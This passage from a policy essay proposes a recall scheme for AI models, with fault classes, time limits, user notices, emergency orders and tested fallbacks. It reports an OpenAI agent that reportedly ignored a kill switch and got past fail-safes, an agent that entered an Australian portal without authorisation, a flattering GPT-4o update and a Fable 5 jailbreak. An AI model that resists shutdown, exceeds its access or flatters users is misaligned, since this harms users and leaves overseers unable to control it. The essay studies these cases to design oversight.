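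Some ethicists have suggested a different trigger for recall, modelled on self-driving cars. A car's maker defines the conditions in which it may drive, such as a maximum intensity of rain. Similarly, each profession's norms could set limits for the AI systems used in it, and a system that broke them would face recall. For example, Meta's Galactica invented scientific references, which prevents other scientists from checking a claim. But all current language models sometimes invent references, and because this test doesn't distinguish occasional lapses from dangerous ones, it would require recalling every model.

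In *From bans to recalls*, a Brookings Institution brief, Bernstein (2026) proposes recalls for companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. She wants companies to prove that new chatbots are safe before launch, as drug makers must, but regards recall as the most urgent tool because so many are already in use. She argues that proposals to "ban" companion bots for children amount to recalls, since companies could return to the market after redesigning their products. A recall power would also help companies that want to be careful, which now lose users to more addictive rivals.

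The argument about competition is convincing, but the relabelling hides an important difference. A device recall starts with a finding about a particular product, whereas a ban on a category also removes products that nobody has linked to harm. The evidence on companions is mixed. Bernstein cites research in which heavy, long-term use increased loneliness, but also a study in which 3% of participants said the companion app Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. This supports different rules for different groups of users more than removing everything at once.

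### What developers have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that 12 developers had published by December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, but most of these conditions applied to models not yet released. Amazon, for example, promised not to deploy a model whose dangerous capabilities it could not contain. Microsoft promised to pause "development and deployment" in such a case, which may or may not include switching off a model that customers already use.

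Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was more specific and set out a small graduated scheme. If a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could provide immediately, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve interim measures, such as blocking some answers or using a weaker model for a particular subject. If those were not enough, Anthropic would "de-deploy" the model, replace it with one below the danger threshold, and restore the original once it met the required standard. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the 2025 text may not describe what the company would do now.

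These policies mostly cover help with weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Few of them would apply to a chatbot that flatters people, though Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation. They also leave the decision to the company. Under OpenAI's policy, its leadership may accept the remaining risk after hearing from an internal safety group.

### Defining the product

A corrective order has to identify what it covers, and a model's name doesn't do that reliably. OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times under one name, and xAI made Grok malfunction by changing the instructions given to an unchanged model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards and users. The best unit for an order is therefore a version of the weights together with its system prompt, classifiers, tools and conditions of access. None of the proposals defines the unit this way,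 although medical software already carries an identifier with a version number.

If each combination had its own number, an order could cover Fable 5 as Anthropic offered it to the public and let vetted partners keep using Mythos 5. The order would also have to cover later versions until the fault was fixed, because otherwise a developer could change one line of the prompt and claim to have a new product.

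### Classes, measures and time limits

The UK's four classes for defective medicines each have a set response, which makes them a better starting point than the FDA's three. The table adapts the UK classes to AI.

| Class | Finding | Default measure | Time limit | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fault is causing deaths, serious injuries or the loss of an essential service, or probably will within days | Switch off the faulty version or function and move users to the fallback | 24 hours | The authority, dependent firms and affected users |
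| 2 | The fault could cause serious harm, but this is rare or nobody knows how likely it is | Roll back, or restrict the feature or group of users concerned | 48 hours | The authority, dependent firms and affected users |
| 3 | The harm is temporary or reversible | Correct the model in place, for example with a prompt edit or stricter classifier | 5 days | Dependent firms; entry in a public log |
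| 4 | Harm is unlikely | Repair it in the next release | None | Internal record |

The 48-hour and five-day limits come from the UK regulator. The 24-hour limit replaces its "immediate" and is about as long as the GPT-4o rollback took. The pairing of classes with AI measures is an inference from the cases, and no regulator has tried it. A developer could choose a measure other than the default if it gave written reasons. Each time limit would start when the developer had reason to believe that the finding applied, including from an outsider's report.

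When a product has hundreds of millions of users, serious harm to somebody is likely in any given week, whichever version is running. If faults were classified by all such harm, every fault in a popular chatbot would be in Class 1. They should be classified only by the harm that the faulty version causes beyond what the fallback would cause, because the corrective action replaces one with the other. Regulators compared alosetron with untreated bowel disease for a similar reason.

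One objection is that AI has no base rates, meaning reliable figures for how often each kind of fault leads to harm. Suppose 300 users a week come to serious harm with the old version of a chatbot and 310 with the new one. Weekly totals vary by chance, so the developer would need about 24 weeks of counts for each version before the difference reached two standard errors, far longer than a scheme with a 48-hour limit would allow. Published case collections are also small. *M-CARE* (2026) catalogues 20 behavioural disorders in AI models, and only one of these cases, the GPT-4o update, affected a product at full scale.

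But medical regulators often act without base rates too. Case reports were the best evidence for most of the drug withdrawals that Onakpoya and colleagues studied. A scheme could start with provisional classes and improve them as cases accumulate. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes this for hospitals, which already hold meetings to review deaths and complications. Reviewers would record what triggered each AI failure, how the system went wrong, how the failure affected the patient's care, and what was done to correct it. In one example, an AI recommends an unsuitable medicine despite an interaction with another drug, and the hospital adds an automatic interaction check and a pharmacist's review.

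*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) sorts responses to AI incidents in a similar way, from removing a feature to court action. It also has a category for organisations that formally deny responsibility or harm. If a public log used common categories like these, an authority could eventually see which corrections tend to fail. When choosing a default measure, that matters as much as how often the fault occurs.

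### Telling users and dependent firms

Notices to users would follow the example of medical recall letters. A notice should identify the faulty version, the dates when it ran and the kind of answer that users should no longer trust, and it would go directly to account holders who used that version. O'Brien and colleagues suggest notifying safety-critical customers first, such as makers of mental health apps, then other businesses and then individual subscribers. Firms that build on the AI model would have to pass the notice to their own users, as medical distributors do.

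Jailbreaks need an exception to immediate full disclosure, because publishing the method before the repair would help attackers. The software industry usually tells the affected companies in confidence first and the public later. The developer could still tell users at once that it had restricted a function, without explaining how the jailbreak worked.

Contracts also need to allow for corrections. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a developer that has guaranteed customers a minimum uptime may feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model. They recommend exceptions for emergencies, and clear terms on refunds or credits so that their cost does not delay a decision.

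### Who decides, and on what evidence

A company should let many people stop a model but only a few restart it. O'Brien and colleagues cite the cord that lets any worker halt a Toyota production line, and Amazon's decision to let support staff pull defective products from sale. They also describe Covid-19 trials that drug makers paused after participants fell ill. The company or an independent safety board could call for a pause. The board then investigated and recommended whether to restart, and regulators reviewed its advice. AI developers could copy this arrangement, with outside experts advising on the restart.

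The American proposals differ on who should decide when a company refuses to act. The FRONTIER Act would leave the decision to the commerce secretary. Under a draft that Anthropic has circulated to lawmakers, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. A judge is less likely than a cabinet secretary to have a quarrel with the company. But the draft covers only imminent threats of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, and it would regulate Anthropic, its author.

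Because an emergency leaves no time for a prior hearing, device law puts the order first and the hearing afterwards, and an AI scheme could do the same. If a developer had not acted on a Class 1 or Class 2 fault in time, the authority could impose the default measure on written grounds, once it or an independent laboratory had reproduced the fault. If harm was already under way, the laboratory could confirm the fault after the order. The order would lapse after 10 working days unless a hearing officer from outside the department found it more likely than not that the fault had been classified correctly. The officer's decision could then be appealed to a court. Faults in Classes 3 and 4 would not justify an emergency order.

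The 10-day limit is a suggestion, and it would have ended the suspension of Fable 5 only about a day early. The larger benefit would have been a written case that Anthropic could answer. Maldonado proposes a similar process, with written notice, a chance to respond, fixed timelines and an appeal. Before restricting a hosted American model, she would also require a demonstration that the capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems. That is a sound test for a shutdown, but it should not decide whether a fault deserves a notice or a repair.

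### A fallback that works

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for risk managers, notes that writing a shutdown power into law is easier than knowing whether anyone has tested the procedure. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that California's recommendations include regular tests by independent bodies to check that a model cannot resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

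One reason to insist on tests is an incident reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, in which an OpenAI agent failed to respond to a kill switch, got past several fail-safes and had to be stopped manually.

A developer that switches off a model its customers depend on also has to restore service. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that change themselves, argues that a rollback should be a tested recovery procedure. Besides the old prompt, the developer may need earlier versions of the agent's tools and of the rules that route requests, and a copy of its memory in a format the older version can read.

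A developer could send a small share of its traffic to the fallback model every month to test whether customers' software still works with the older model and whether the company has enough computers to run it for everyone. The fallback also needs its own current safety evaluation. GPT-4o, for example, was an available and popular fallback for GPT-5 but was more sycophantic. None of the bills requires monthly tests of a fallback model, and the tests would cost money because the developer would have to maintain models it would prefer to retire.

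### Closing a case and bringing a model back

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops the harm from spreading, from remediation, which removes the cause. The time limits in the table apply to containment. A case should stay open until the developer has found the cause, repaired it and tested the repair against the original fault and new variants of it. For Classes 1 and 2, outsiders should repeat the tests. The licensed verifiers proposed in California's recommendations could do this. According to UA.News, they would have access to the models and give the state their unredacted findings.

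The original corrective-action order should include the conditions for a model's return, as a device maker's recall plan does. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for returning a model capable of catastrophe, and they accept that some models should never return. Bernstein would make companies prove that a recalled companion bot is safe.

Nobody can prove that a general chatbot is safe in every conversation, so a developer's proof should cover the fault that led to the order and any new problem the repair may have caused. The burden of proof could vary by class. A developer would need approval to bring back a Class 1 model. For Class 2, it could publish its tests and restore the model after five days unless the authority objected, much as EU countries are taken to accept another member's device measure if they don't object. For Class 3, a log entry would be enough. This division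 is a suggestion, and its weakness is that a short-staffed authority might let the five days pass without reading the tests.

### Protecting those who report

Formal recalls may discourage companies from making small repairs or disclosing faults. The table makes small repairs less of a burden by leaving Class 4 repairs out of the public log and requiring only a brief entry for Class 3. Companies would then be tempted to put serious faults in the lower classes, so the authority would need to inspect a sample of both the log and the internal records. If it finds a misclassified fault, the penalty should leave the company worse off than if it had reported the fault correctly.

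Device law already lets a firm report a correction without admitting that the product hurt anyone. For AI, Maldonado proposes confidential handling of jailbreak reports and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith. She also proposes a standard system for rating jailbreaks, like the one for software vulnerabilities, so that "severe risk" has a consistent meaning. A rule against shutting down a whole model solely because of an unconfirmed report would also protect companies that, like Amazon, report flaws in models they depend on.

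O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI developers could pool part of the loss from withdrawing a model, as shipowners pool large losses in mutual insurance clubs. The pool would need rules to stop members from taking risks at the others' expense. Because a few companies dominate the field, it would be small and one long shutdown might exhaust it, but even partial cover would make it easier to withdraw a model early.

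### Open weights

None of the measures in the table would work on a copy of a model on someone else's computer. California's report acknowledges this problem, according to Al Bayan. Most large deployments run on rented computers, so cloud companies could stop serving a dangerous open model or identify who was running it, but they could not do this for private copies.

Maldonado therefore argues that any evaluation requirement for open-weight models should apply before publication. The requirement could be based on the classes. The developer would assume that users will remove every safeguard and retrain the model, and then determine which class the result would fall into. If it would be Class 1, the developer should not publish the weights. It could first release other models in hosted form for some months, while it can still correct them, and publish the weights only if no serious fault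 appeared.

A hosted trial would catch ordinary faults such as flattery, but it would reveal less about what attackers could do with the weights. It would also lose some of the benefits of open research and would not bind developers in other countries. Maldonado suggests that sanctions or other international remedies may be necessary for foreign models.

### Three test cases

By Sunday, April 27, 2025, OpenAI's staff could see that the GPT-4o update had made the model too flattering. Under the scheme, this would be a Class 2 problem because serious harm was possible but rare, and the default response would be a rollback within 48 hours. OpenAI finished its rollback in about that time. The scheme would have added a notice to people who had used the faulty version, a report, and an outside check of the cause.

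The table is less useful for the days before Sunday, when the evidence consisted of good test scores and a few testers' doubts, which would have looked like Class 4. An automatic limit on complaints, like the one in the fictional case, might not have helped either, because users in the trial had liked the flattery. The trigger would have had to be a sycophancy test, set before release, that compared the new version with the old.

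It also works poorly if the flattering model has been in service for a year. Removing GPT-4o within 48 hours in August 2025 would have repeated the abrupt loss that distressed its users. In such cases the developer should use its right to depart from the default, for example by routing only the riskiest conversations to another model and retiring the flattering one gradually.

The narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 would have been Class 2 because the likelihood of serious harm was unknown, and the default for that class is to restrict the feature concerned. Anthropic could have sent all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 within 48 hours, the kind of interim measure its 2025 policy described. Customers would have kept Fable 5 for everything else. Security staff would have lost a useful tool for days instead of weeks if an independent laboratory had quickly run the reported tasks on other models.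 If those models had done equally well, the case would have dropped to Class 3, and Anthropic could have lifted the restriction while it improved its classifier.

This answer depends on the restriction working. If the bypass could also disguise a hacking request as ordinary coding, sending cybersecurity requests elsewhere would not catch it, and only a wider shutdown would contain the fault. The five-day limit for Class 3 may also lead a rushed developer to produce a classifier that blocks even more legitimate work. The table does not cover the suspected Chinese access to Mythos, which concerned Anthropic's choice of customers.

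**An agent that enters someone else's system.** EU device law counts near misses as serious incidents, and an AI scheme should likewise put any unauthorised entry in Class 2 or higher, whatever the agent found. Judged only by its results, the Australian portal breach would belong in Class 3 or 4, and OpenAI could have fixed the model without telling the portal's owner. That class would be too low, because only luck determined what was in the files the agent opened.

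The default measures would still fail the victim, because a rollback changes what the agent does next but does not close the files or undo a payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember past work, distinguishes restoring an agent's memory, unwinding a half-finished task and reversing an effect on the outside world. Reversing outside effects is the rarest of these capabilities, and it requires the developer to have recorded the action. Two well-known benchmarks for agents check whether an action was correct, but not whether the system could trace and undo a wrong one.

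Agents therefore need two rules that the table lacks. The developer should notify the owner of the affected system within a fixed time, perhaps the 72 hours in New York's law, and hand over a log of what the agent did. Actions that nobody can reverse, such as deleting another company's data, need a safeguard before the agent acts. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends identifying such actions before switching the agent on and applying stricter controls to them.

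Even the 24-hour limit may be too long for agents. O'Brien and colleagues note that in 2012 faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. A human response within a day would not have helped, so an agent with access to money or critical systems needs an automatic cut-off that works in seconds. Some cut-offs will be false alarms, and the developer should decide in advance which customers can tolerate an unnecessary interruption.
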